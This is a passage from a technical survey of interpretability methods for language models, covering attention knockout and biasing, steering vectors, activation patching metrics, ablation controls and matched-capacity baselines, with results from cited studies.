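Different attention weights can still give the same output. In Llama-3.1-8B, each head's value vectors have 128 components, so keeping the head's output fixed imposes 128 equations on the weights. The requirement that the weights sum to 1 adds another. With 400 visible positions, this leaves at least 271 independent directions in which the weights can change, at least slightly, without changing the head's output. In contexts shorter than about 130 tokens, usually no change to the weights keeps the output exactly the same.

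The finding that LSTM classifiers often did well with uniform attention is less relevant to transformers. The LSTM had already mixed each word with its neighbours before the attention layer, so an unweighted average often contained enough information. In a standard transformer, attention is the only way to move information between positions, so making it uniform in every layer should hurt performance far more.

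The LSTM's mixing also helps explain why Jain and Wallace found low correlations, since the correlations rose when each vector came from a single word. Current models mix content across positions in every layer, so they have the same problem.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to pasted weights also applies to masks and large biases, which can put a head in a state it never reaches by itself. The result shows how the model responds to that state, which may differ from how it normally works.

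### Attention knockout

Attention knockout blocks chosen positions from attending to others and measures the change in the output. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues used it to study factual recall on prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", where "Eiffel Tower" is the subject and the remaining words state the relation.

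1. Run the model on prompts that it completes correctly, and record the probability $p$ of each answer.
2. Choose a reading position, here the last token, and the positions to block, here the subject.
3. In several consecutive layers, set every head's attention score from the reading position to the blocked positions to minus infinity.
4. Run the model again, record the new probability $p'$, and calculate the relative change $(p' - p)/p$.
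5. Move the block to a different range of layers and repeat. Then do the same for other positions, such as the relation words.

Blocking attention at several layers at once matters because the same information could otherwise reach the last token one layer earlier or later. Geva and colleagues found that blocking attention to the subject hurt predictions most in the middle to upper layers, while blocking attention to the relation words hurt them in earlier layers. They concluded that the last token receives information about the relation first and about the subject later.

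A fall in probability after a knockout has two possible causes. The model may have lost the content at the blocked positions, or the attention that went there may have disrupted the head by going elsewhere. Running the knockout with two different contents, $s$ and $s'$, in the same positions helps to separate them. If $Y$ is the outcome, the effect of the content that depends on the blocked connection is

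$$\left[Y_{\text{open}}(s) - Y_{\text{open}}(s')\right] - \left[Y_{\text{blocked}}(s) - Y_{\text{blocked}}(s')\right]$$

In the two-token example, raising A's value contribution by 1 increased the score by 0.9. With A masked, the score is 5.0 for both contents. The formula gives 0.9, the correct effect of the content. Comparing the open and masked runs for the original content alone gives a misleading rise of 4.41.

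Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues made this kind of comparison with their paired safety prompts, but the comparison still can't rule out that the model switched to a backup route.

### Where the extra attention comes from

A head's weights must sum to 1, so a position can gain attention only if others lose it. Let $c_j$ be the amount that position $j$ would add to the answer's score at full weight, and let $S$ be the head's current score. Adding a small bias $b_j$ to the position's attention score changes $S$ at the rate

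$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial b_j} = a_j\,(c_j - S)$$

As with masking, the sign of the effect depends on whether $c_j$ is above or below $S$, the head's weighted average. A bias therefore measures the signal's effect relative to that of the tokens that lose attention. If the bias has no effect, the signal may be useless, or it may be just as useful as those tokens.

In *Inherited Heads*, Das (2026) traced where the attention came from in Ultravox, an audio language model. The model heard six people speak in turn and had to describe what one of them talked about. In 100 selected heads, Das added a bias $B$ to the attention scores of one speaker's segment and subtracted $B$ from those of the other five. One would expect this to move attention from the other speakers to the chosen one.

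That can be true only up to a point. Suppose a head gives 5% of its attention to the chosen speaker, 25% to the other five, and 70% to the prompt and an attention sink. The other speakers can lose at most 25 percentage points, so any larger gain for the chosen speaker must come partly from the prompt and the sink. The table compares this invented head with Das's measurements.

| Bias $B$ | Example: attention on chosen speaker | Example: share of gain from other speakers | Ultravox: share of gain from other speakers |
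|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 77% | 82% |
| 5 | 91% | 29% | 17% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 26% | 7% |

At a bias of 5, the model described the chosen speaker in 98.7% of trials, and a larger bias barely raised this. But of the attention the chosen speaker gained, 42% came from the prompt and 41% from the sink. Das had not tried changing only the attention to the sink, which would show whether reducing it contributes to the effect.

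The descriptions still followed whichever speaker Das chose, so that speaker's content must have reached the output. The redistribution makes it harder to tell whether the intervention worked because the heads received more of the chosen speaker, less of the other speakers, or less of the prompt.

### When steering takes attention from needed tokens

In some cases the displaced tokens are the ones the task depends on. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied steering vectors added to the queries of attention heads. Adding a vector $r$ with strength $\lambda$ changes the gap between the attention scores of positions $j$ and $m$ by

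$$\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{d}}\; r \cdot (k_j - k_m)$$

where $k_j$ and $k_m$ are the two keys and $d$ is their length. The steering leaves the attention weights unchanged only if this is zero for every pair of positions.

Luo and colleagues defined a head's focus set as the smallest group of tokens that together receive 80% of its attention in an ordinary run. In prompts of about 250 tokens, the focus set usually had fewer than 30 tokens. When they steered Llama-3.1-8B towards power-seeking answers, the focus set lost at least 10 percentage points of attention in 31% of cases, counting each head at each generated token as one case.

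They then corrected the steering by removing the parts of the vector that most strongly shift attention from the focus set to other tokens, but only in the 20% of heads most prone to such shifts. The table compares the original and corrected steering on 100 school mathematics problems, at a somewhat higher steering strength.

| Condition | Correct answers | Wrongly said information was missing | Power-seeking score (1 to 4) |
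|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 75% | 0% | 1.15 |
| Ordinary steering | 53% | 11% | 2.50 |
| Corrected steering | 70% | 1% | 2.43 |

In one problem, a pizza delivery cost $15 and the task was to find the total with a tip. The steered model replied that it could not answer because the cost of the pizza was not provided. One would expect such replies if the steering had pulled attention away from the numbers.

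A further experiment used a steering vector meant to make answers more truthful. It split the vector into the part that the correction keeps and the part it removes, and applied each part to only the most affected heads. Accuracy is the average across a common-sense test and the mathematics problems.

| Steering in the most affected heads | Truthfulness score | Accuracy | Cases with a large loss of focus |
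|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 72.9 | – |
| Whole vector | 54.5 | 43.8 | 48.2% |
| Part kept | 53.5 | 66.9 | 11.8% |
| Part removed | 47.8 | 54.5 | 33.4% |
| Part removed, scaled to the length of the part kept | 52.3 | 28.2 | 56.5% |

Accuracy fell as the focus set lost attention more often. In the last row, the kept and removed parts had equal lengths, but the kept part did much less harm, so a difference in length can't explain the result. This is good evidence that the loss of attention caused much of the damage, although it comes from one model and one steering target.

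When researchers test an intervened signal with a steering vector, a fall in accuracy shows that the vector affected the model, but the concept it represents may have nothing to do with the fall. A vector for an unrelated concept could do similar damage by drawing attention away from the same tokens.

### Does behaviour follow when attention moves?

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* tested whether increasing attention to function tokens, such as articles, prepositions and punctuation, helps a model keep track of its context. The researchers added a bias of up to 2 to the attention scores of these tokens in every head. This raised the average weight on function tokens five positions back from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in LLaMA-3.2-1B.

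The reported increase of 16 to 24% is therefore relative to a small starting weight. It does not mean that 16 to 24% of all attention moved. The increase is also surprisingly small, since a bias of 2 multiplies a token's weight by 7.4 relative to tokens without a bias. If the biased tokens hold a share $F$ of a head's attention, each of their weights grows by a factor of

$$\frac{e^b}{1 + F\,(e^b - 1)}$$

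A rise of 16 to 24% would fit a head that already gave function tokens about 80% of its attention. Otherwise, the bias may not have taken full effect.

None of the four models improved overall, and LLaMA-3.2-3B did somewhat worse, although that result comes from only two random seeds. OPT-1.3B gained an average of 1.6 percentage points at short distances but lost an average of 0.3 points at long ones. The researchers conclude that average attention describes a model's processing but does not drive it.

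This experiment only weakly supports that conclusion. The researchers report the effects in percentage points of "degradation", which they define as the fall in attention with distance, so the figures may not measure behaviour. They also confirmed the change in attention only at a distance of five tokens, but many of the null results are at distances of 40 or more.

A separate test of fact retrieval is easier to interpret. The models read four invented facts and had to rank the right name above three others. When the relevant fact was 10 tokens back, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 36.0% of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 35.5%. At 80 tokens, they succeeded in 84.0% and 58.5%. LLaMA-3.2-1B's attention falls more steeply with distance, so its lower score at 80 tokens is what we would expect if attention played a role, although the researchers present the gap as evidence against one. Both models improved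 with distance while their attention fell, which is better evidence for the researchers' view, but it is still uncertain because the spacing between the facts also changed.

Adding new function tokens had a clearer benefit than directing more attention to existing ones. When the researchers inserted commas at likely clause boundaries, GPT-2's probability for a word 80 tokens away fell by 0.007, compared with 0.029 when they inserted random content words. A new comma adds a position where the model can gather information, whereas an attention bias only reweights existing positions. However, the researchers put the content words in random places, so placement may explain some of the difference.

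### Testing heads chosen by their attention

Experimenters often use attention weights to choose heads, then intervene on those heads to see whether the choice was right. Das compared two ways of ranking heads by attention. The "mass" ranking picks the heads that give the most attention to the speaker named in the question. The "selectivity" ranking considers only a head's attention to the six speakers and picks the heads that direct most of it to whichever one the question names. Das then tested each ranking causally with a steering experiment.

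| Model | Heads in both top 100s | Success with mass ranking | Success with selectivity ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 69 | 64.7% | 98.3% |
| SALMONN | 37 | 80.7% | 90.7% |
| Ultravox | 4 | 1.7% | 99.0% |

The mass ranking includes heads that attend heavily to the audio regardless of the question, as sink-like heads might. The selectivity ranking largely filters them out. A similar approach could work for an inserted signal, by looking for heads whose attention changes when the task requires a different part of the signal.

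The mass ranking's failure on Ultravox could come from steering early layers instead of from the ranking itself. Its heads were in layer 6 on average, while those from the selectivity ranking were in layer 23, and Das had no random set of heads from the earlier layers for comparison. Weighting attention by the length of the projected value vectors raised the mass ranking's success only to 20.3%.

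Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HeadMem*, found that attention identified important heads fairly well in one case. They ranked heads by how much attention went from the words of a question to the location of its answer in a long text. They removed the top heads by setting their outputs to zero at every position, and measured how well the model answered 160 questions about texts of about 32,000 tokens. For comparison, they removed random heads from the same layers.

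| Model and number of heads removed | Score before removal | Heads chosen by attention | Random heads, median (range) | Random sets that did as much harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 16 | 82.5 | 54.4 | 79.3 (52.6–85.5) | 3 of 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 64 | 82.5 | 7.1 | 48.2 (37.8–70.7) | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 16 | 71.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 (52.8–71.2) | 0 of 23 |

These heads mattered more than typical heads from the same layers. In Laya, by contrast, attention from markers to names did not predict which heads mattered. The difference may be because Ma and colleagues knew where each answer was and used a task that depends on looking things up. The heads they chose mostly match words in the question to the same words in the text. But the experiment tests everything these heads do, not only their attention to the answer.

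The random control sets also varied in how much harm they did. In Llama, 3 of the 23 random sets did as much harm as the chosen 16 heads. A randomly drawn set would rank that high for harm about one time in six. The five most harmful random sets all contained one of two heads in layer 8. Removing one of these heads alone lowered performance by 17 points, but the attention ranking had picked neither of them.

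Das found even greater variation when steering Ultravox with random heads. Five sets of 29 heads, matched for layer, gave success rates from 0.8% to 65.0%. An experimenter who used only one random set for comparison could have concluded either that the chosen heads were essential or that they were no better than chance, depending on the set.

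## How to measure the signal's effect on the outcome

A direct test of use is to change the signal's content, rather than the attention weights, and compare the model's answers. The result depends heavily on what replaces the signal in the comparison run.

### Four contrasts

Let $Y$ be an outcome such as accuracy, averaged over the same test items in every condition. The model runs once with the real signal ("on") and once with each of the zeroed, absent and swapped controls. Four outcome contrasts follow:

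$$\begin{aligned}
\text{content effect} &= Y_{\text{on}} - Y_{\text{zeroed}} \\
\text{slot effect} &= Y_{\text{zeroed}} - Y_{\text{absent}} \\
\text{total effect} &= Y_{\text{on}} - Y_{\text{absent}} = \text{content effect} + \text{slot effect} \\
\text{specific effect} &= Y_{\text{on}} - Y_{\text{swapped}}
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose a model answers the same 1,000 questions in each condition, with these invented results:

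| Condition | What the slots hold | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| On | The item's own signal | 540 |
| Swapped | Another item's signal | 538 |
| Zeroed | Zero vectors | 510 |
| Absent | No slots | 545 |

The content effect is +3.0 percentage points, the slot effect −3.5, the total effect −0.5 and the specific effect +0.2. An experimenter who ran only the on and zeroed conditions would report that the signal helps by 3 points, while one who ran only the on and absent conditions would report a loss of 0.5 points.

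The swapped control explains the difference. Another item's signal raises accuracy from 51.0% to 53.8%, so 2.8 of the 3.0 points come from having some real content in the slots, and only 0.2 from the content being right. The zero vectors may simply disrupt the model more than the vectors normally there. A slot effect of −3.5 points is realistic because it is within the range Farazi and colleagues found for zero-filled slots in several of their designs. If the model was trained with the signal, the absent control still includes the effects of that training, which only a retrained comparison model can remove.

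Random swapping can understate the specific effect. If a signal takes one of four equally common values, a random swap leaves the value unchanged for a quarter of the items, so the measured effect is only three-quarters of the effect of a wrong value. Choosing donors whose signals differ is better. The specific effect can also be large because a wrong signal misleads the model, even if the right one doesn't help. Accuracy is then lower in the swapped condition than in the zeroed one.

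### Accuracy, probability and logit difference

Accuracy is easy to interpret, but it changes only when an answer goes from wrong to right or back. The probability of the right answer is continuous, but *How to use and interpret activation patching* states that adding 2 to a logit can raise that probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. The probability hardly moves near certainty. Going from 99% to 99.9999% takes a rise of 9.22 in the answer's logit, according to *Forbidden Facts* (2023).

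The logit difference, which is the right answer's logit minus a chosen wrong answer's, avoids this compression. It equals the logarithm of the odds between the two answers, so an increase of 1 always multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The choice of metric can change the conclusion. When *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 XL during factual recall, the last token of the subject looked more important when measured by probability than by logit difference.

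*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) notes that because the logit difference has no upper limit, very large values on some items can offset failures on others in the average. If a signal lowers the difference by 1 on nine items and raises it by 20 on a tenth, the average change is +1.1. But the logit difference also picks up partial effects that are too small to change any answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* generally recommends continuous metrics but describes discrete ones as a good fit for confirming a result. Accuracy is the natural main outcome for a claim that a signal improves a model's answers, with the logit difference reported beside it.

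### Balanced flips

A model can change many of its answers while its accuracy stays the same, if as many go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Researchers have documented this well in compressed models. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) calls these changes "flips" and found rates of up to 13.6% under some compression methods.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original. In 145 of them, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in half of those, more than 7% of items had changed between right and wrong. In the most extreme case, 34 of 198 items went from right to wrong and another 34 from wrong to right. McNemar's test, which checks whether changes in one direction outnumber those in the other, correctly gave p = 1.0, although a third of the results had changed.

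The specific effect of +0.2 points in the invented example could hide the same pattern. The model might have answered 32 items correctly only with their own signal and 30 only with the swapped one, but the counts could also be 102 and 100. In the second case, the signal's content decided whether the model was right on 20% of the items, so the model used the content but gained almost nothing from it.

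Counting changes between right and wrong still misses items where one wrong answer replaces another, so the share of items whose answer changes at all is also worth reporting.

Some answers may flip without any intervention, because batch size and item order can affect rounding inside the model. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of compressed decision models, measures this noise floor by rerunning the uncompressed model with other batch sizes and row orders. It also reports the "answer shift", half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of answer probabilities. This measure detects changes too small to flip an answer.

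### Pairing, intervals and equivalence

Running the same items in every condition makes the comparison much more precise. Suppose that 50 items are right only with the real signal and 20 only with zero vectors, which gives the content effect of +3.0 points. If $b$ and $c$ are these two counts and $n$ is the number of items, the standard error of the paired difference is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

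The standard error of the paired difference is 0.83 points, which gives a 95% interval from +1.4 to +4.6 points. Treating the two conditions as separate samples of 1,000 would give an interval from −1.4 to +7.4, and the effect would look uncertain because that interval includes zero.

A bootstrap gives a similar interval and works for any metric. The experimenter draws 1,000 items at random with replacement, keeps each item's results from all the conditions together, and recalculates the contrast. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the values form the interval. If several questions share a passage or an image, their results are not independent, so the experimenter should draw whole passages or images instead of single questions.

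A null result means little unless the test could have detected an effect. A positive control checks this by inserting something the model should certainly use, such as a plain statement of the right answer. This might raise accuracy by 40 points, which would show that inserted information can affect the model's answers but not that the test could detect a 2-point effect. Planting the answer in only a random 4% of items checks whether the test can detect an effect that small. If the model gets about half of its answers wrong without help, accuracy should rise by about 2 points.

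Even with a good positive control, a non-significant difference does not prove that the effect is zero. To support a claim of no meaningful effect, the experimenter sets an equivalence margin before looking at the results and checks that the whole interval lies inside it. Choosing the margin afterwards would allow almost any null result to pass. With a margin of ±2 points, the two versions of the specific effect lead to different conclusions:

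| Right only with own signal | Right only with swapped signal | Specific effect | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 30 | +0.2 | −1.3 to +1.7 | Negligible effect on accuracy |
| 102 | 100 | +0.2 | −2.6 to +3.0 | Undecided |

Fitting the interval inside a margin of ±1 point would require far more data. Even with the smaller number of flips, it would take about 3,700 items, assuming the estimate stayed at +0.2.

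### A shifted readout with little effect on the answer

An internal measurement can change a lot while the answer hardly changes. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) demonstrated this in Qwen3.6-27B, a 64-layer language model. Each prompt contained a table that assigned symbols to four languages, followed by a passage in one of them. The model had to give the symbol for the passage's language, which the prompt never named.

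Mazaheri ran the model on a donor passage in a different language and patched internal states from that run into the last positions of the target prompt. This works like a swapped control with a predicted outcome. Suppose the target passage is in Japanese and the donor in Swedish, and the target prompt's table maps Japanese to K and Swedish to V. If the patch carries the donor's language and the model uses it, the answer should change from K to V. Each prompt has its own table, so the model can't generally get V by copying the donor's answer.

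A patch that merely disrupted the model would also produce V some of the time. Mazaheri therefore subtracted the average rate of the two remaining symbols from the rate of the predicted one. If a patch left the model guessing evenly among the four symbols, this difference would be zero on average. In one of his earlier runs, he had instead compared with the unpatched model and got six false positives.

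He also measured the internal state with a "Jacobian lens", which uses an average linear map to estimate which words an intermediate state would make more likely at the output. Patching the attention output of layer 39 clearly shifted this readout towards the donor's language, but the model switched to the predicted symbol in only 1 of 80 pairs. It switched in none when he patched only one head's part of that output, and in 29 when he patched the whole residual stream at the same layer.

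The predicted symbol's lead over the two remaining symbols, a continuous measure, rose significantly, by 2.56 with the residual-stream patch and by 0.35 and 0.44 with the two smaller patches. The smaller patches pushed the model towards the predicted answer, but rarely far enough to change its choice. The attention patch could therefore look inert if only changed choices were counted.

The lens readout barely reflected this difference. All three patches moved the donor's language up the lens's ranking by a similar factor, roughly 40 to 70. Across individual pairs, the correlation between the readout shift and the change in the symbol's lead was at most 0.27.

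The residual stream holds everything that earlier layers have added, so a larger effect on the answer is unsurprising. The important finding is that the size of the readout shift did not reflect this larger effect. That finding comes from one model, one layer and one random pairing of targets with donors.

The choice of pairing can change which effects are significant. In a second task, which required tracking objects as they swapped places, Mazaheri tested 42 components with four random pairings. He found 21, 19, 15 and 23 significant effects, but only 14 components were significant every time. Most of the unstable results came from single heads with tiny effects. A swapped control also depends on which item supplies the replacement, so it is worth repeating with several pairings.

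Mazaheri also checked how often the model answered correctly. When he patched the residual stream at layer 48 or later, the predicted symbol still ranked above the other two, but accuracy fell from 92% to about 20%. He did not count these results as transfer of the language, because such a late patch replaces most of the remaining computation.

### Removing and restoring an effect

A component can be important to an effect without being able to produce it. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, therefore tested attention heads for both properties. They gave Pythia-410M, a small language model, prompts with 200 symbols, each either B or C. The outcome was the logit difference between two arbitrary words, "various" and "successful", neither of which was correct. The count effect, $\Delta$, is the change in this difference between prompts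 with 50 Bs and prompts with 150.

They scored each set of heads on removal ("shrink") and recovery ("match"):

$$\text{shrink} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{ablated}}|}{|\Delta|}, \qquad \text{match} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta - \Gamma|}{|\Delta|}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{ablated}}$ is the count effect that remains after zeroing the heads' outputs. $\Gamma$ is how far the logit difference shifts towards the other count's answer after patching in the heads' average outputs from prompts with that count. Suppose the count effect is 2. If ablation leaves 0.4, shrink is 0.8. If patching shifts the logit difference by 1.5, match is 0.75, but if it overshoots with a shift of 3, match falls to 0.5. Li and colleagues average match over both directions, from few Bs to many and from many to few.

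Either score can mislead if used alone. Ablation can remove an effect by disrupting the model in general. Patching can change the response even if the effect survives ablation because other heads also carry it. A search that gave equal weight to both scores selected these sets of up to 12 heads:

| Order of the symbols | Heads selected | Effect removed | Match | Effect removed by random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
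| All Bs first | 1 | 90.6% | 0.97 | 2.0% |
| All Cs first | 12 | 65.5% | 0.76 | 4.3% |
| Alternating | 3 | 91.6% | 0.91 | 6.1% |
| Random | About 7 | 86.6% | 0.82 | 6.9% |

The random sets had the same number of heads in each layer as the selected ones. The selected heads also affected comparisons between other counts, but sets chosen for one order often worked poorly for another.

To see whether the results carried over to ordinary language, Li and colleagues wrote prompts with 16 reports about a state, such as whether an item was open or closed. The task was to judge whether more reports supported one state than the other, and the model's accuracy was 77.2%. Ablating eight heads selected only on symbol prompts with "yes" and "no" as the answer words lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points. Ablating matched random heads lowered it by 0.8 points, and ablating heads selected on the language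 task itself lowered it by 15.2 points.

This is good evidence that some of the same heads matter in both tasks, but it does not show that they count evidence. Both tasks end in "yes" or "no", so the heads might only help write the answer. The figures also lack confidence intervals. A later version with three models found falls of 4.9 to 8.6 points, but selected the heads with only one random seed.

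For an inserted signal, $\Delta$ would be the signal's specific effect on the logit difference. The experimenter would ablate the heads in runs with each of the two contents, then patch in the heads' outputs from runs with the other content.

### Unnatural replacement values

Every ablation replaces what it removes with something else, and the replacement can itself impair the model. Mazaheri included a control question about whether the passage contained a question mark, which did not depend on the passage's language. Setting the feed-forward output of layer 39 to zero lowered accuracy on this question by 22 percentage points, while replacing it with its average over other examples lowered accuracy by only 2. Setting the residual stream at the same layer to zero lowered accuracy by 50 points, but replacing it with its average raised accuracy by 8.

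Mean ablation, which replaces the signal with its average over the other examples, is often a better choice than replacing it with zero. The average can also be unnatural, since it may lie between groups of states and resemble none of them. Resampling avoids this by using a real state from another input, as a swapped control does, though that state may not fit its new context. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes another remedy, optimal ablation, which chooses replacement values that distort the model as little as possible.

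*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found unnatural states across a wide range of intervention methods. These states can be harmless, but they can also activate hidden circuits and produce misleading results.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, checks for this with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a state lies from the average relative to the usual spread in each direction. It flags states with a distance above 2. Without further scaling, this distance grows with the number of components, so an ordinary state with 4,096 components would typically have a distance of about 64. A threshold set from a separate sample of ordinary states is safer.

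### Compensation by later layers

Ablation can also understate a component's contribution, because later layers may make up for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter model and 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one layer's output at a time with the same layer's output from another prompt, then measured how later layers' direct contributions to the answer's logit changed. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit.

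In some cases, a later attention layer compensated by contributing more than before. In others, late feed-forward layers that normally lower the answer's logit lowered it less. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the logit and a later layer responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. McGrath and colleagues therefore warn against treating a component as unimportant just because ablating it has a small effect.

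*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found that models of several families and sizes compensate for the ablation of single heads on ordinary text. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so that ablating a helpful head improved the prediction. Part of the compensation occurred because removing a head's output usually shortens the residual stream, and the rescaling step before the logits then enlarges what remains. By a rough measure, this offset about 30% of a head's direct contribution.

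To reduce these problems, Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation, holding the rescaling factor at its original value, or using path patching, which changes a component's output only along chosen connections. Holding all later components at their original values isolates the direct effect. Comparing this effect with the full effect of the ablation shows how much the later layers changed the result.

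Later work suggests that some of the apparent repair is ordinary processing. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added, even without ablation, and the size of the correction depended on how much the previous layer had added. If an experimenter ablates a layer, the next one may therefore have less to reverse, which would look like compensation.

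### Patches that activate dormant pathways

Researchers often patch only the one direction in an internal state that they expect to represent a particular concept. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can change the answer through a pathway the model does not normally use.

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output. Its hidden state is $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second number plus the third. The first number has no effect on the output. The second could affect it but is always zero, so it is dormant. For an input of 1, the state is (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. Suppose we patch from a run with input 3, whose state is (3, 0, 3), along the direction that combines the first two numbers equally. The state becomes (2, 1, 1), and the output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. The patch produces the same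 output as changing the input to 3, even though the third number, which normally carries the input to the output, is still 1.

They found a similar case in GPT-2 small. Their sentences mention two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John gives something to, so the right next word is "Mary". Patching a learned direction in one feed-forward layer to change which name seemed to come first reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. Patching the layer's whole state increased that preference by 8%.

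To test for a dormant pathway, Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that the layer's output matrix ignores. That part can't affect the answer by itself, so removing it should barely change a genuine effect. Removing it reduced the effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. The effect of a residual stream direction that they considered faithful to the model's computation dropped only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

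Other researchers dispute how often this happens and whether such effects are illusions at all. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) reports a reply by Wu and colleagues, who would read well-supported cases as evidence of hidden causal structure in the model. Tanyel and Ayvaz instead measure how much of an effect exceeds what patching the whole state produces.

They proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the answer in the opposite direction. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, one learned direction in the final state moved the answer to a film-review question 2.98 times as far as replacing the entire input did. The method used to find this direction kept rewarding larger effects during training. When training instead targeted the effect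 of replacing the input, the results at the final state came close to that target across 14 models.

Changes in attention weights can contribute to misleading measurements. At the word "cherished" in layer 10 of the same model, patching the whole state produced 10% of the effect of replacing the input, while patching a learned direction produced 86%. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held the later attention weights fixed, the learned direction produced only 9%. Most of its effect therefore came from redirecting attention in a way that patching the whole state did not.

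They recommend reporting the effect of patching a learned direction alongside the effect of patching the whole state at the same place, and repeating the test with attention held fixed. If patching the learned direction has an effect but patching the whole state does not, the result is not evidence that the model uses that place. For an inserted signal, swapping the entire content of the slots avoids this problem because no direction has to be learned.

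## How to separate the signal from the capacity added with it

Researchers who add a signal to a model usually also add positions, parameters and further training. Any of these can raise accuracy, so a gain over the unmodified model doesn't show that the model uses the signal's content.

In *Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning* (LIVR), Li, Shang and colleagues (2025) added 16 learned "latent" tokens to the prompt of a vision-language model and fine-tuned the model on visual tasks. In one task, the model had to choose which of two boxes better fits an object in a photograph. Qwen3-VL-4B chose correctly 59.0% of the time before training and 83.6% with LIVR. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 1,000 examples, without latent tokens, reached 79.5%. Training on the task therefore accounts for 20.5 of the 24.6 points gained, and everything else LIVR adds accounts for the other 4.1.

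A matched-capacity control receives the same additions as the model under test, but without the informative signal. If $Y$ is accuracy, the control splits the gain into two parts:

$$Y_{\text{signal}} - Y_{\text{original}} = \left(Y_{\text{control}} - Y_{\text{original}}\right) + \left(Y_{\text{signal}} - Y_{\text{control}}\right)$$

The first bracket is the effect of the added capacity and training. The second is the part the signal's content can explain, if the control is the same in every other respect.

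### What to match

- Number and position of tokens. Extra tokens give a model more places to compute, even if they are blank. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, put filler such as rows of dots between a question and its answer. DeepSeek V3, a large language model, then solved 61% of small systems of equations instead of 31%. Filler placed before the question did not help.
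- Trainable parameters. *Memorilla* (2026) compares memory modules for a frozen language model. Two simpler designs had almost the same number of parameters as the proposed one (190.15 million against 190.19 million) but scored 31.1 and 33.9 against its 44.0, so parameter count doesn't explain the gap.
- Size and spread of the vectors. Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, tested Monet, a vision-language model that produces latent tokens before it answers. Replacing these tokens with zero vectors cut the accuracy of one version from 76% to 41%, but removing them altogether gave 78%. The zeros had disrupted the model, and the fall had little to do with lost content.
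- Training data. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Memory*, suspected that their own model might outperform Monet because of its training data. They retrained Monet on that data, and its average accuracy hardly moved, from 67.6% to 67.5%, compared with 69.7% for their model.
- Training steps and tuning. Both models need the same number of updates and the same effort in choosing settings. Otherwise one may win because its developers tuned it better.

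Researchers have several ways to take out the content while keeping most of these resources:

| Control | What it keeps | What it takes away |
|---|---|---|
| Learned tokens without content | Positions, parameters and training | Anything specific to the example |
| Content from another example | Positions, parameters and realistic vectors | The match between content and example |
| Shuffled features | The same set of values | The link between each value and its token |
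| Repeated input | Extra positions and computation | New information |
| Random vectors | Positions and, if scaled, vector size | All meaningful structure |

The content-free soft prompt that Farazi and colleagues trained belongs in the top row. No row matches everything. For example, repeating the input adds positions but no parameters.

### Control tasks and pause tokens

Researchers who train probes faced a similar problem earlier. A probe with enough parameters can learn to map internal vectors to almost any labels, so its accuracy may reflect its own capacity. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed training the same kind of probe on a control task with random labels and subtracting:

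$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

When they applied this to labelling parts of speech, simple linear probes were more selective than larger neural ones of similar accuracy.

A control with random labels has to rule out the shortcut the probe could be using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a state from a written-out chain of reasoning will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The control therefore shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.26 to 0.28 on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

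A control task can also contain usable information by accident. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) assigned a random part of speech to each distinct word. One probe scored 74.5% on this task, 19.8 points below its score on the real one. This made it look like the least selective probe, even though another test had indicated the opposite. Because every occurrence of a word had the same label, a probe could learn the label from a vector that identifies the word.

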